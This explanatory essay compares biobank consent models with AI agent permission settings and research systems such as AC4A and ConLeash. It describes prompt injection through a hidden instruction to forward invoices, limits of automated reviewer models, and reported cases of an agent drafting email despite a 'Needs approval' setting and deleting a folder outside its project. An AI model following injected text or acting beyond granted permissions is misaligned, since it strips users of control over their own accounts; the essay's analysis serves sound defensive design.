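# Tiered and Dynamic Consent as Models for AI Agent Permissions

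## What are tiered and dynamic consent, and what is an agent permission system?

Tiered consent and dynamic consent are two ways of asking for a person's permission before anyone knows exactly what it will cover. Both come from medical research, mainly from biobanks, which store blood, tissue and other human samples for later studies. Under tiered consent, the donor makes a separate choice for each listed category of use. Under dynamic consent, the donor and the biobank stay in contact, usually through a website, so that the biobank can send news and ask new questions and the donor can change or withdraw earlier answers.

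An agent permission system does a comparable job for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools they can use to act, such as email, files or payments. Its rules determine which actions the agent may take without asking, which need the user's approval each time, and which are off limits.

### Why biobanks needed something other than specific consent

Specific consent, meaning agreement to one described use, has been the standard in medical research since the second half of the twentieth century. A researcher explains a study's aims, methods, risks and likely benefits, and the participant agrees to that study or declines it. This requires a study to explain, but a biobank collects the samples first. Barnes, Aboy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* that often nobody, including the researchers, knows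 at the time of donation how the samples will later be used.

Asking each donor again before each new study is slow and expensive when there are thousands of donors, and it may not protect them. *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* (Wiertz and Boldt, 2022) discusses consent fatigue, in which people who receive one similar request after another stop reading and agree out of habit.

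The donor's future is as hard to describe in advance as the research. *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* (Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove, 2025) gives the example of a healthy 25-year-old who donates a blood sample and lets researchers read her present and future health records. The records contain nothing sensitive when she agrees, but years later they may include mental illness, substance use or domestic violence, and she might well refuse if asked again. Usually nobody asks, and she has probably forgotten what she signed.

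### The consent models

Broad consent was the first widely used answer. The donor agrees once to a wide but limited range of future research, and a review body, usually an ethics board, checks whether each new study fits within that range. Participants in UK Biobank, for example, agree to long-term storage and use of their information for "health-related research purposes (even after my incapacity or death)". The US rules for federally supported research have allowed broad consent since 2018.

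Blanket consent, which Wiertz and Boldt call general consent, drops the limits and the review, so the donor agrees to any future use. The line between broad and blanket consent is less clear than the names suggest. *‘It is an entrustment’* (Tindana, Molyneux and colleagues, 2017) defines both as covering future research of any kind at any time, and distinguishes them only by the governance that comes with broad consent. European data protection law is stricter, according to Rothstein and colleagues, and allows consent to the use of health data only if it narrows the purposes to specific areas and types of research question. A donor asked for "broad" consent would do well to find out who reviews later studies and by what criteria.

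Tiered consent splits the single agreement into parts. A short real example is the US National Cancer Institute's model *Consent Form for Use of Tissue For Research*, meant for patients about to have a biopsy or surgery. It never uses the word "tiered", but it has the structure. The patient circles yes or no beside each of three statements, which permit:

- keeping the leftover tissue for research on cancer;
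- keeping it for research on other health problems, with diabetes, Alzheimer's disease and heart disease as examples;
- contacting the patient later about taking part in more research.

A patient can therefore consent to cancer research only, or consent to both kinds of research but decline further contact. The form does not describe the studies themselves. Under its terms, a patient who changes their mind can say so at any time, and researchers will then stop using any remaining tissue.

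*An e-consent framework for tiered informed consent for human genomic research* (Tamuhla, Tiffin and Allie, 2022) offers a longer form, an electronic template with eleven separate consents. They include access to medical records, use of the data in international studies, use in research on population origins and ancestry, and the return of individual results, with separate answers for results that a doctor can act on and results that nobody can. Each question directly follows the information it depends on, and participants can later withdraw some consents and keep the others.

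Dynamic consent changes the timing of the choices. The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study, in a rural district of northern Italy, has used it since 2011 and is probably the best documented case. Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022), in *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*, describe how it works. Each of the 13,393 participants filled in an on-screen form at the study centre. Some answers had to be yes for the person to take part at all, such as consent to storage in the biobank. Five were free choices that the participant could change later, through a password-protected page called MyCHRIS or by telephone:

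- sharing data with named research partners;
- sharing data through research databases;
- being open to contact about new studies;
- what happens to samples and data after death or incapacity;
- which individual results to receive.

Within this frame the research areas are broad (cardiovascular, neurological, metabolic and cancer research), so CHRIS combines broad consent, a few tiers and a continuing communication channel. The models can be combined, even though listing them separately makes them look like rivals. Wiertz and Boldt go further and describe dynamic consent as a platform on which several models can run, rather than a model of consent itself.

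The channel proved useful during the pandemic, which no form written in 2011 could have mentioned. The CHRIS team set up a COVID-19 study and used the existing platform to reach more than four thousand people in a short time. The team also revised the categories after asking participants for their views, replacing the question about individual results with choices on four types of result.

Between 2011 and 2018, though, only 22 participants, roughly one in 600, changed any of their choices. The others may have been content, or most of them may never have gone back to look. A 2014 survey of a subsample found that participants valued being able to change their choices. This lends some support to the first explanation, but people can value an option and still forget about it. Mascalzoni and colleagues run the study they describe, and they did not formally evaluate outcomes.

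Meta consent is another variant, in which donors choose how the biobank should seek their permission for each category of research. A donor might choose to be asked about every study in one category and to give broad consent once for another.

Broad consent remains common in practice, and institutions add the other models to it. *Navigating tensions between scientific advancement and ethical practice in biobanking*, a 2026 interview study in Japan, found that every institution in its sample used broad consent and that some also considered tiered or dynamic models.

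### What each model protects

Wiertz and Boldt compare the models against five concerns: the donor's self-determination, medical progress as a public good, public participation in setting the rules, justice between social groups, and trust between donors and researchers. Their argument depends mostly on the first two.

In theory, specific consent protects self-determination best, because the donor knows what the study is for and can decide whether to support it. It also places the heaviest burden on research. Broad consent is the easiest for research but gives the donor the least information and control. Self-determination is also a reason to allow broad consent, since forbidding it looks paternalistic when a competent adult is happy to give it.

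Tiered consent tries to protect the donor's values with less burden than study-by-study requests. It has two weak points. Someone has to record the choices so that they stay attached to the sample, or a researcher ten years later cannot honour them. Someone also has to define the categories, and in *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2019) doubt that this is as easy in practice as in theory once new research areas and methods appear. A donor whose values fit none of the categories can choose specific consent, if the form offers it, but researchers must then ask that donor about each study.

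Dynamic consent is meant to give participants the control of specific consent without the paperwork when the biobank uses it to ask about each study. It depends on people having internet access and being comfortable online, and frequent requests can bring back consent fatigue. CHRIS dealt with the access problem by keeping paper materials and a telephone line.

Wiertz and Boldt conclude that no consent model is best everywhere. Specific consent matters less where data protection is strong, institutions are accountable and the public trusts them, so less specific consent may be acceptable there. This seems right, and it implies that a biobank can sometimes do more for its donors by improving its safeguards than by adding another question to the consent form.

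### How an AI agent acts, and where permission comes in

An agent works in a loop. The user gives it a task in ordinary language, and the model generates a first step. If a step needs something outside the conversation, the model produces a tool call, which is a single request to one tool with its arguments. For an email, the arguments would be the recipient, subject and text; for a payment, the payee and amount. Conventional software then carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which generates the next step. Even a small task can take dozens of rounds.

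Many products connect their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. A tool provider runs a server that lists each tool's name, description and accepted arguments. Any agent application that follows the protocol can read the list and call the tools. This makes it easy to add tools, including ones the agent's maker has never examined.

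The permission system checks each tool call against a set of rules before the call runs. Each rule usually has one of three settings. An allow rule lets the call go ahead, an ask rule pauses it until the user answers, and a never rule blocks it (some products label this setting "deny" or "blocked"). An ask rule produces a permission prompt, which is an on-screen request to approve or refuse that one action. An allow rule that the user sets in advance is a standing permission. It might cover a whole tool, such as everything the calendar can do, or only calls whose arguments stay within a limit, such as payments under $50.

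A rule of this kind controls what the agent can do, which may be more than the user asked for. For example, an agent with permission to send mail can send the wrong mail. Any action outside the user's task is overreach, even if the agent has technical access to perform it.

Outsiders cause some overreach through prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page, a shared document or an incoming email. The model receives the user's request and the hidden text in the same input, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which has the user's authority. If it follows the hidden instructions, the resulting tool call can look ordinary, and a standing permission for that tool will allow it.

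### A two-night work trip

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a two-night trip to another city for a meeting. The agent has access to her mail, calendar, files and a payment card. She agrees to spend up to $200 on rail and $180 a night on a hotel, for a maximum of $560, and asks the agent to message the host with her arrival time. She can list some, but not all, of what follows before the agent starts.

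| Action | What she can settle beforehand | What emerges only during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invitation and check dates | Which mailbox and calendar the agent may read | What else is in those messages |
| Buy rail tickets | Rail only, up to $200 | Whether any fare within the limit gets her there on time, and whether it is refundable |
| Book a hotel | Two nights, up to $180 a night | Taxes and deposits on top of the room rate, and the cancellation terms |
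| Write to the host | One recipient and one purpose | The exact wording, and whatever the host writes back |

The middle column could easily become a set of rules. The right-hand column is harder to turn into rules, even for actions she listed. She set a price for the hotel but said nothing about whether the booking should be refundable, and she may not have an opinion until she sees the difference in price.

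Other possible actions appear nowhere in her request. The host replies that the meeting has moved to the following afternoon, so she now needs a third night. The hotel asks for a copy of her passport, which is in her files. Her calendar shows dinner with a colleague on the first evening, which should be cancelled. A message that looks like a booking confirmation contains a hidden instruction to forward her recent invoices to an unfamiliar address. The agent has the technical access to do all of this. She would probably approve one or two of these actions, might hesitate over the passport, and would certainly refuse to send the invoices.

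She could write a longer request, which would help with the refund terms and perhaps with the passport, but she cannot include the host's reply before the host has sent it. The CHRIS participants of 2011 were in a similar position with a COVID-19 study. She waits minutes instead of years, and she may be reachable when the question comes up, but like them she has to agree now to acts that no one can describe until later.

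## Which consent models do today's agent permission settings resemble?

Agent products now offer several permission settings, ranging from a prompt before every action to no prompts at all. Most of these roughly correspond to consent models that biobanks use. The pairing below is an interpretation, because the makers write about modes and rules rather than consent, and it fits some settings much better than others. The examples come mainly from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and chatbot ChatGPT, and Microsoft's Windows 11.

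| Consent model | Agent setting it resembles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | A prompt for every action | Manual mode in Claude Code |
| Tiered consent | Allow, ask and never rules | App permissions in ChatGPT, file access in Windows 11 |
| Broad consent | An automated reviewer, meaning a separate model that allows, blocks or escalates actions | Auto mode in Claude Code, Auto-review in Codex |
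| Blanket consent | A mode that skips all checks | bypassPermissions in Claude Code, full access in Codex |
| Dynamic consent | Settings the user can change or revoke later | The settings page for each agent in Windows 11 |

### A prompt for every action

Mistral AI's agent, Work, has the simplest arrangement. According to Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*, it asks for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. Manual mode in Claude Code does much the same for programmers. According to Anthropic's documentation, it prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network.

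Approving a single prompt resembles specific consent because the approval covers one described act. A research participant, however, agrees to a whole study after hearing its purpose, and does not sign a new form for each blood test. Claude Code's plan mode is closer to that. The agent looks through the files and writes a plan without changing the source code, and the user then approves the plan, edits it or sends it back. Users seem to take plans more seriously than single prompts, since they reject plans far more often. However, approving the plan also moves the session into another permission mode. The first option on the usual menu is auto mode, in which a reviewer, rather than the user, checks the individual steps.

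### Allow, ask and never

ChatGPT can connect to outside apps such as email, and OpenAI lets workspace administrators choose what it may do in them without asking. Under "Always ask", it needs approval even to read. "Allow read actions" lets it read without approval but not make changes, and "Allow low-risk actions" also lets it make some changes without approval. For eligible apps, OpenAI also lists "Allow all actions". Each setting seems to allow everything the previous one does and more, whereas the questions on the National Cancer Institute's tissue form are independent of one another.

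OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* adds that account-wide defaults can be in place before the user connects any particular app. Such a default is convenient, but it somewhat resembles broad consent because it covers apps the user has not chosen yet.

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a Windows preview feature, off by default, that gives each agent its own account on the computer. For each agent, the user picks one of the three classic settings, "Allow Always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow". The choice covers six folders together (Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos), and access means both reading and writing. A user therefore cannot let an agent sort her photographs while keeping it out of her documents. On the same page, Microsoft says privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". Permanent access to all six folders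 does not meet that standard. The text dates from December 2025, and Microsoft promised finer controls before general release.

Claude Code's settings are much more detailed. A user can write allow, ask and never rules for a tool or a particular command, and the never rules hold in every mode. Another mode, dontAsk, is meant for unattended automated runs. It treats silence as refusal, as a consent form should, and blocks every action that would otherwise produce a prompt. The agent can do only what the user has approved in advance, plus harmless things like reading files in the project.

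### Handing the decision to a reviewer

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, serves as the review body. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, then allows most read-only actions and file edits in the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. By default, the classifier blocks many kinds of actions, including releases to live systems, mass deletion of cloud storage and the sending of sensitive data to outside addresses. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

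Codex runs commands in a sandbox, a set of limits enforced by the operating system. By default, the agent can change files only in the current workspace and cannot use the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the automated reviewer, if the user has turned it on, checks only requests that already need approval, such as a request to leave the sandbox. Low- and medium-risk requests can go ahead if policy allows them. High-risk requests need sufficient authorization from the user, and the policy refuses critical ones. OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that the reviewer can make mistakes and is not a deterministic guarantee.

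The automated reviewer is an unusual ethics board. A board normally considers a study once, before it starts, and is supposed to be independent of the people who want to run it. This reviewer rules on single actions within moments, and here it comes from the company that makes the agent. Broad consent is only as good as its review body, so the reviewer's quality matters a great deal. Anthropic reports, from its own comparison, that its classifier catches many more dangerous commands than people do.

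The range of permitted actions can also change without the user doing anything. Anthropic has blocked new kinds of action in successive versions of Claude Code, so a software update changes what a user in auto mode has in effect agreed to. These changes have so far narrowed the range, which few users will mind, but nothing guarantees that later updates won't widen it.

In 2026 Anthropic changed auto mode from an option to the default. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March as a research preview for one business plan, and it became generally available in July. From August 14, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode, as announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An update of October 22 extended the default to new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans, with the rollout due the following week. By late November,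 interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code started in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organizations using Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

Auto mode differs most from broad consent in a biobank because it can apply by default. A Claude Code user who has never chosen a mode starts in it and has to opt out, while a donor has to sign before the broad terms apply. The user sees a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode, and can switch back with a keystroke.

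OpenAI has kept the older default, so Codex sends approval requests to the user unless she turns on Auto-review. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, still recommended "Ask for approval" for most tasks in September 2026, and users of the desktop app had to enable the other modes in the settings before they appeared in the menu. Two leading companies have thus chosen opposite defaults for who should decide when the user has expressed no preference.

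### Skipping the checks

Claude Code's bypassPermissions mode removes both the prompts and the classifier. Anthropic said in its August post that 25% of interactive sessions started in this mode, so it was not rare before auto mode became the default. The corresponding option in Codex turns off both the sandbox and the approvals, and OpenAI marks it as not recommended.

Even bypassPermissions falls slightly short of blanket consent. The user's never rules still apply, and a command that would delete the home directory normally still brings up a prompt, though a further setting removes it. Anthropic also advises using the mode only in an isolated environment, such as a container (a sealed-off part of the machine). A user who follows that advice has agreed to anything the agent might do, but only in a place where it can do little harm.

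### Changing a permission afterwards

Dynamic consent depends on people being able to revisit their earlier choices. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined 21 proposed permission systems, most of them from academic papers, and found that only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two of those six allow changes only between sessions, so a user who sees a long-running agent do something she dislikes can't change its permissions until the session ends.

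Some of the other proposals differ from dynamic consent. Two update their rules from the user's answers to prompts but give her no way to prevent or reverse the update, so permission she gives in one situation may carry over to others. Five predict a policy from her request and the context instead of asking her for rules. This may work well, but predicting what she would agree to is not the same as getting her agreement.

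The designers had other priorities. Michael and Roesner identify three in the literature, though no system achieves all of them. These are low effort for the user, a formal basis for the rules, and deterministic enforcement, which gives the same result each time because it does not depend on a model's judgement.

The researchers found that commercial agents were better at letting users edit permissions but still had serious gaps. In late May and early June 2026, they tested five: the Claude chatbot, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, its agent mode, and Codex. They set up fresh accounts and, where there was a permission to grant, gave the agents access to a test mailbox or folder. Then they ran the same kinds of task under each available setting, withdrew the permission, and checked whether the agent could still act.

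The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking the user for approval, and the tool call was marked in the browser's log as not requiring approval. When asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the request, though a model's account of its own behaviour is weaker evidence than the log. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. An unsent draft does little harm, but the user had chosen specific consent and was getting something like broad consent, and could avoid this only by blocking or disconnecting the tool.

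Michael and Roesner could find no way within Claude Cowork to revoke permission to read or delete files in a folder once a user had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions stayed in the history and still had it when reopened. Users could otherwise remove access only through the operating system's controls, where available, or by uninstalling the app.

The researchers found that OpenAI's products prompted users for approval either constantly or not at all. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and users could not grant it in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. Codex was the most transparent because its Auto-review was off by default and had a visible switch, but that switch applied to every tool in the session at once.

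Two researchers made these observations of closed products over a few weeks, and some are probably out of date. The finding about ChatGPT's chat mode almost certainly is, because by July OpenAI was replacing its earlier confirmation control, where possible, with app permissions that allow approval in advance. These permissions govern connected apps, so they do not obviously apply to agent mode's remote browser. The finding about hidden approval may also be out of date, because since Anthropic's October change, automated review has been the announced default in most of its apps. In that announcement, Anthropic did not explain what happens to a tool set to "Needs approval" or mention Cowork's folder permissions. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reports that OpenAI has also removed Codex's "full-auto" option and retired its "untrusted" approval policy, under which only known-safe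 read operations ran without a prompt.

Even a fully editable setting lacks the other half of dynamic consent, a continuing channel of communication. Claude Code has parts of one, such as a list of recently blocked actions that the user can approve for another try. CHRIS participants hardly ever changed a choice, which suggests that an edit button on its own may get little use.

### Where donors and users differ

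A donor consents to other people's research, while a user gives an agent permission to do her own tasks. Every prompt she leaves unanswered delays those tasks, so she has a reason to say yes that a donor does not have.

Consent to research protects people from contributing to research whose purpose they reject, so biobank categories describe purposes, such as cancer research or ancestry research. The user of an agent chooses the purpose herself. She needs protection from an agent that misunderstands her or follows instructions a stranger hid in a web page. A list of purposes she supports will not help much with either, so her categories have to describe actions and the damage they could do if they were mistaken.

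Agents also request permission much more often than biobanks request consent. CHRIS participants filled in one form and could forget about it for years, while Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts. Most of the burden of specific consent falls on researchers in biobanking, but with agents almost all of it falls on the person giving permission. Michael and Roesner point to earlier research in which people overwhelmed by prompts granted too much. The agent setting most like specific consent may therefore protect users least, because they stop reading the prompts.

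The user also doesn't always decide what an agent may do. Anthropic lets an organization's administrators fix the starting mode for everyone or turn auto mode off, and OpenAI lets them set defaults for a whole workspace. A biobank donor, by contrast, has no employer making some of the choices. Sometimes the permissions also have to restrict the user. Michael and Roesner give the example of a customer service agent, which serves many people with conflicting aims and must not let any one of them determine what it may do.

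## What categories could pre-authorized actions be sorted into?

Each allow, ask or never rule covers a category of actions that someone has to define. Designers have sorted agents' actions by the tool used, by the tool and its arguments, by the resource the agent touches, by the consequence for the user, and by whether the user can undo the action.

The user arranging the two-night work trip could write rules under any of these schemes. As an illustration, the table covers three of the surprises in her task, assuming that any action outside her allow rules triggers a permission prompt.

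| Sorted by | What she allows | A third hotel night | Passport copy to the hotel | Invoices to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Mail, files, booking, payments | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Tool and argument | Two nights up to $180 each; mail to the host | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt |
| Resource | Hotel bookings for two dates; files in the trip folder; messages to the host | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt |
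| Consequence | Spending and sending, but not access to private information | Runs | Prompt, if the file counts as private | Prompt, if the files count as private |
| Reversibility | Anything she can undo | Runs if refundable | Prompt | Prompt |

The narrower schemes catch more, but she has to write more rules to use them.

### Tools and arguments

Sorting by tool is easy to build because every tool already has a name, but the name gives little information about what the agent will do with the tool. The mail tool that the agent uses to write to the host is the same one it would use to forward the invoices. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from an office. A user permanently allows file search so that the agent can find prices in a sales folder, and the agent later uses the same permission to search the whole home directory. Some products let users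 apply such a rule only while the agent is working in one project folder, but the tool can still search elsewhere during that work.

Rules about arguments fix much of this. The trip's price limits and its one approved recipient are all arguments, so the user could write them down almost as she said them. But *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) points out that each rule applies to only one tool. If she caps the hotel tool at $180 a night and the agent books through the hotel's website, the cap doesn't apply. She would also have to learn the argument names of several tools just to book a trip.

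### Resources

AC4A, Sharma and Grossman's research system, attaches permissions to the resources an agent accesses, whichever tool it uses. Each application describes its contents as a tree. In a calendar, for example, years contain months and months contain days. A permission pairs a place in the tree with an action, usually read, write or create. Permission to read June 2026 therefore covers every day in that month and no others.

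When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application uses the arguments to work out which permissions the call needs. AC4A then subtracts the permissions the user has granted. If nothing remains, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, AC4A blocks it and shows the user what is missing. Suppose a user has let the agent read two days of her calendar, and the host moves a meeting so that the agent now needs to read three. AC4A subtracts the two days she has granted and shows her that the agent needs one more.

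How much access the user has to grant depends on how finely the developer has divided the permissions. For a request covering January 1 to February 15, a function that divides by day would list 46 days. One that divides by month would list two months, and the user would have to grant access to all of February.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a task much like the work trip. The agent looked for free dates in Outlook Calendar, booked a flight on Expedia and tried to pay from a wallet. With permission to read only June's calendar, it could not read July's or add an event on June 29. It needed the user's permission to search for flights, "create" permission for a particular flight before booking it, and separate permission to read her credit card. The same permissions worked when the agent used a browser, because AC4A covers the forbidden parts of a page before the agent sees them.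 The demonstration shows that the mechanism works in these applications, but because the researchers triggered the forbidden requests deliberately, it doesn't show how often AC4A would interrupt an ordinary task.

Some of the trip's rules don't fit these categories well. AC4A can't directly express "checkout under $200", so a developer would have to model checkouts below that limit as a separate resource. "Write" usually includes deletion, so permission to move Tuesday's dinner also allows the agent to delete it, or to delete something else on Tuesday.

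The mappings also need upkeep, which Sharma and Grossman consider the most significant practical limitation. They wrote a working mapping for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's help, but a page redesign could break it. By default, the agent can see any part of a web page that the mapping leaves out.

### Consequences and reversibility

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) proposes four categories for people who don't write software: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Three more technical labels underlie these categories: the type of action, the sensitivity of the data, and whether the action affects anyone or anything beyond the user's own environment.

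Categories like these are much easier to understand than tool names, and one spending rule covers the rail ticket, the hotel and any payment tool she adds later. If an action falls into several categories, the most restrictive rule applies. Cancelling the dinner might count as deleting and, if the calendar notifies her colleague, also as sending.

The drawback of these categories is that they are coarse. Booking a $170 room and booking a $900 suite both count as spending, and writing to the host and writing to a stranger both count as messaging. In Yan's user study, three of the four categories included both actions the task required and actions that overreached, so neither "allow" nor "never" suited the whole category.

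Sorting actions by reversibility is attractive because it tracks how serious a mistake would be. Yan adapts some ideas from Zhang and colleagues, who classified actions in mobile apps by impact and reversibility. Yan suggests a countdown for reversible actions, in which the agent would go ahead after a short delay unless the user cancelled, and the user could undo the action afterwards. This would suit an action like adding a calendar entry.

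Sorting by reversibility works less well for a hotel booking, since the same tool at the same price can make a refundable reservation or a final one, and the agent may not know which until it reaches the cancellation terms. Reading is also hard to classify, because opening a passport scan changes nothing, yet the user cannot undo the disclosure. Reversibility is probably more useful as an extra test within another scheme than as the only way to sort actions.

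### How ConLeash checks a call

Li and colleagues built ConLeash, which draws on several of these schemes. It sits between the agent application and the tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, and works in four steps.

1. The user can write prohibitions in ordinary language, before or during the session. A language model translates them into formal never rules, which later approvals cannot override.
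2. When the agent makes a tool call, ConLeash holds it while a language model reduces it to four labels: where the input comes from, where the output goes, whether the data is sensitive, and what effects the call has, such as reading, writing, deleting or running a program.
3. A conventional rule engine compares the labels with the prohibitions and with the boundaries the user has already approved. It blocks a call that breaks a prohibition, runs one that lies inside an approved boundary, and otherwise prompts the user.
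4. The prompt offers boundaries of different widths, such as this file, this folder or the folder above it. If the user makes her choice permanent, ConLeash saves it as a rule for later calls.

The third step needs a definition of "inside". For files, the locations run from "exact" (one file) through "parent" (its folder) to "local" (the whole disk), and each contains the one before. Write a call as (*i*, *o*, *s*, *E*), for input, output, sensitivity and effects, and an approved boundary as (*i′*, *o′*, *s′*, *E′*). The call lies inside the boundary when

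*i* ⊑ *i′*, *o* ⊑ *o′*, *s* ⊆ *s′* and *E* ⊆ *E′*.

⊑ means "is the same as or narrower than", and ⊆ means "is contained in the set". All four conditions must hold.

Suppose the agent asks to read the meeting agenda, and the user permanently allows it to read anything in the trip folder. The agent then tries to read two more files.

| | Input | Output | Data | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved boundary | parent | agent's context | not sensitive | {read} |
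| Read the hotel list in the trip folder | exact: inside | agent's context: inside | not sensitive: inside | {read}: inside |
| Read the passport scan elsewhere on the disk | local: outside | agent's context: inside | sensitive: outside | {read}: inside |

The hotel list meets every condition, so the agent reads it without a prompt. The passport scan fails two conditions, and failing one is enough to require a prompt. Even if she lets the agent read the scan, it must prompt her again before emailing it to the hotel, because emailing sends the scan to an outside network and counts as writing.

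When several rules cover the same call, ConLeash applies the most specific one. If the most specific rules conflict, it prompts the user. It also carries the sensitivity label over to copies, so a compressed version of the scan is still treated as sensitive. Combinations of permitted actions raise further problems.

Four labels cannot distinguish one folder from another in the same project, or the host from any other outside recipient, so ConLeash lets a boundary include a pattern for particular files or recipients. The predicates Li and colleagues list for writing prohibitions match labels and text but don't compare amounts, so her price limits would probably need an extension. The rules also cannot express "allow for today".

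A call can cross a boundary without being overreach. The task may now require the third hotel night, but ConLeash would still prompt the user because they have not approved it yet.

### How well ConLeash worked

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 traces, or sequences of tool calls. A language model generated the traces from descriptions of real tools, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. ConLeash allowed 98.3% of benign calls and caught 99.4% of escalations, which are calls that went beyond an approved boundary or broke a prohibition.

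These figures are very good, but the test was narrow. The researchers determined the correct answer for each step by simulating ConLeash's own algorithm with an imaginary user who granted permanent permission whenever asked. The benchmark therefore mainly measures how consistently the language model assigns the labels, and it can't show whether ConLeash asks for permission when people would want it to.

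ConLeash also did worse on longer and more varied work. It got every step right in 96.1% of traces that used one tool server, but in only 82.6% of those that used several, as the work trip would. Some errors occurred because the model labelled a later call more strictly than the similar call the user had approved, which caused an unnecessary prompt. Others involved prohibitions that the rule language could not express. For example, enforcing "never add external attendees to calendar events" would require information about which email domains are external.

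Only two of the 984 traces involved finance, and neither contained an escalation, so the benchmark offers almost no evidence about letting an agent spend money within limits.

Speed is another concern. The abstract gives an overhead of 8.2 milliseconds per step, but that covers only the rule engine. The language model took 4.69 seconds to label each call, so labelling forty calls would take about three minutes. Li and colleagues expect to avoid most of this delay by computing labels in advance and storing them. That should work for repeated calls, but it seems harder when the arguments are unknown until the agent produces them.

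A second test used 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. Among 1,435 tool calls, the researchers identified 291 that crossed a boundary, and ConLeash caught 278 of them (95.5%). Permanent permission for a tool or server caught none. In one session, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another, where a permission prompt would have been useful.

Claude Code's auto mode caught only six of the 291 crossings, but its reviewer checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, while this test counted departures from earlier consent. Li and colleagues acknowledge this difference and treat the two approaches as complementary. Their definition of a boundary also determined what counted as a crossing, which favours ConLeash, the system built on that definition. They report only the crossings ConLeash caught, not how often it would have interrupted the other 1,144 calls.

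In the third test, 16 users each handled some tasks with ConLeash and some with the usual choice of allow, deny or always allow. They granted permanent permissions with a boundary in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, and permanent permissions for a whole tool in 13.3% of their decisions with the usual prompts. Fifteen preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

Li and colleagues regard the extra permanent permissions as a gain for security because each had a limit. This is plausible, but in the screening questionnaire, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. Some may have picked a boundary for the same reason, and a boundary chosen in haste can be much too wide. One of the researchers also moderated every session, which may have made participants more favorable toward the new system.

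All 16 said they would trust ConLeash over a model that approved actions by its own judgement. They were responding to a described disagreement between the two and had not compared them in use.

Participants also wrote 48 prohibitions of their own, and ConLeash correctly enforced 45. One that failed was "don't touch my photos". The researchers rightly call such instructions too vague for the rule language, but most people would phrase them that way.

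### Can a model sort tools reliably?

All of these schemes depend on someone or something putting each action in the right category. Yan tested whether a language model could do this from the information that tool makers provide. Yan's collection contained 538 tools from 36 servers. Three people independently labelled 120 of them, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes cases, and agreed closely but not perfectly.

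Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 classified each tool from its name, description and list of accepted arguments. Yan used 20 of the labelled tools to refine the model's instructions, then tested it on the other 100. Its full set of action labels matched the human set for 69.0% of these tools. When only the main action had to match, agreement was 90.0%.

The gap matters because permission rules can depend on secondary labels. If a tool mainly edits files but can also delete them, a classifier that records only the editing counts as correct under the looser standard, yet the user's rule about deletion never applies. Agreement on the other two labels was 77.8% for data sensitivity and 86.9% for effects beyond the user's own environment.

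Simpler methods did worse than the model-based classifier when Yan compared them on all 120 tools. The classifier matched the full set of action labels for 72.5% of the tools. Searching for words such as "delete" or "send" did so for 43.3%, and dividing tools into read, write and administrator access, as many online services do, did so for 16.7%. The comparison slightly favors the classifier because 20 of the tools were used to refine it.

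The classifier also labelled some tools inconsistently. Yan ran it ten times on each of ten difficult tools and ten clear ones. The clear tools got the same labels every time, but five of the difficult ones got different action labels across runs. A user could therefore connect the same tool on two computers, set the same rules, and get different behaviour.

Yan simulated a "never" rule for each action category. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the share of forbidden tools it missed to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. It didn't help more because the model's confidence fell below the threshold for only three of the 120 tools.

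Yan deliberately included hard cases in the test, so the classifier might make fewer errors on an ordinary set of tools. But the test used honest descriptions, and the maker of a malicious tool could write a misleading one or hide instructions to the classifier in it. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. That seems right, especially for "never" rules, where a user reasonably expects no exceptions.

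### Labelling a tool and labelling a call

Yan's classifier labels a tool once, when the agent application discovers it, and stores the result. The label does not depend on the arguments of later calls, so it describes everything the tool could do, while the user cares about what the agent is doing with the tool now.

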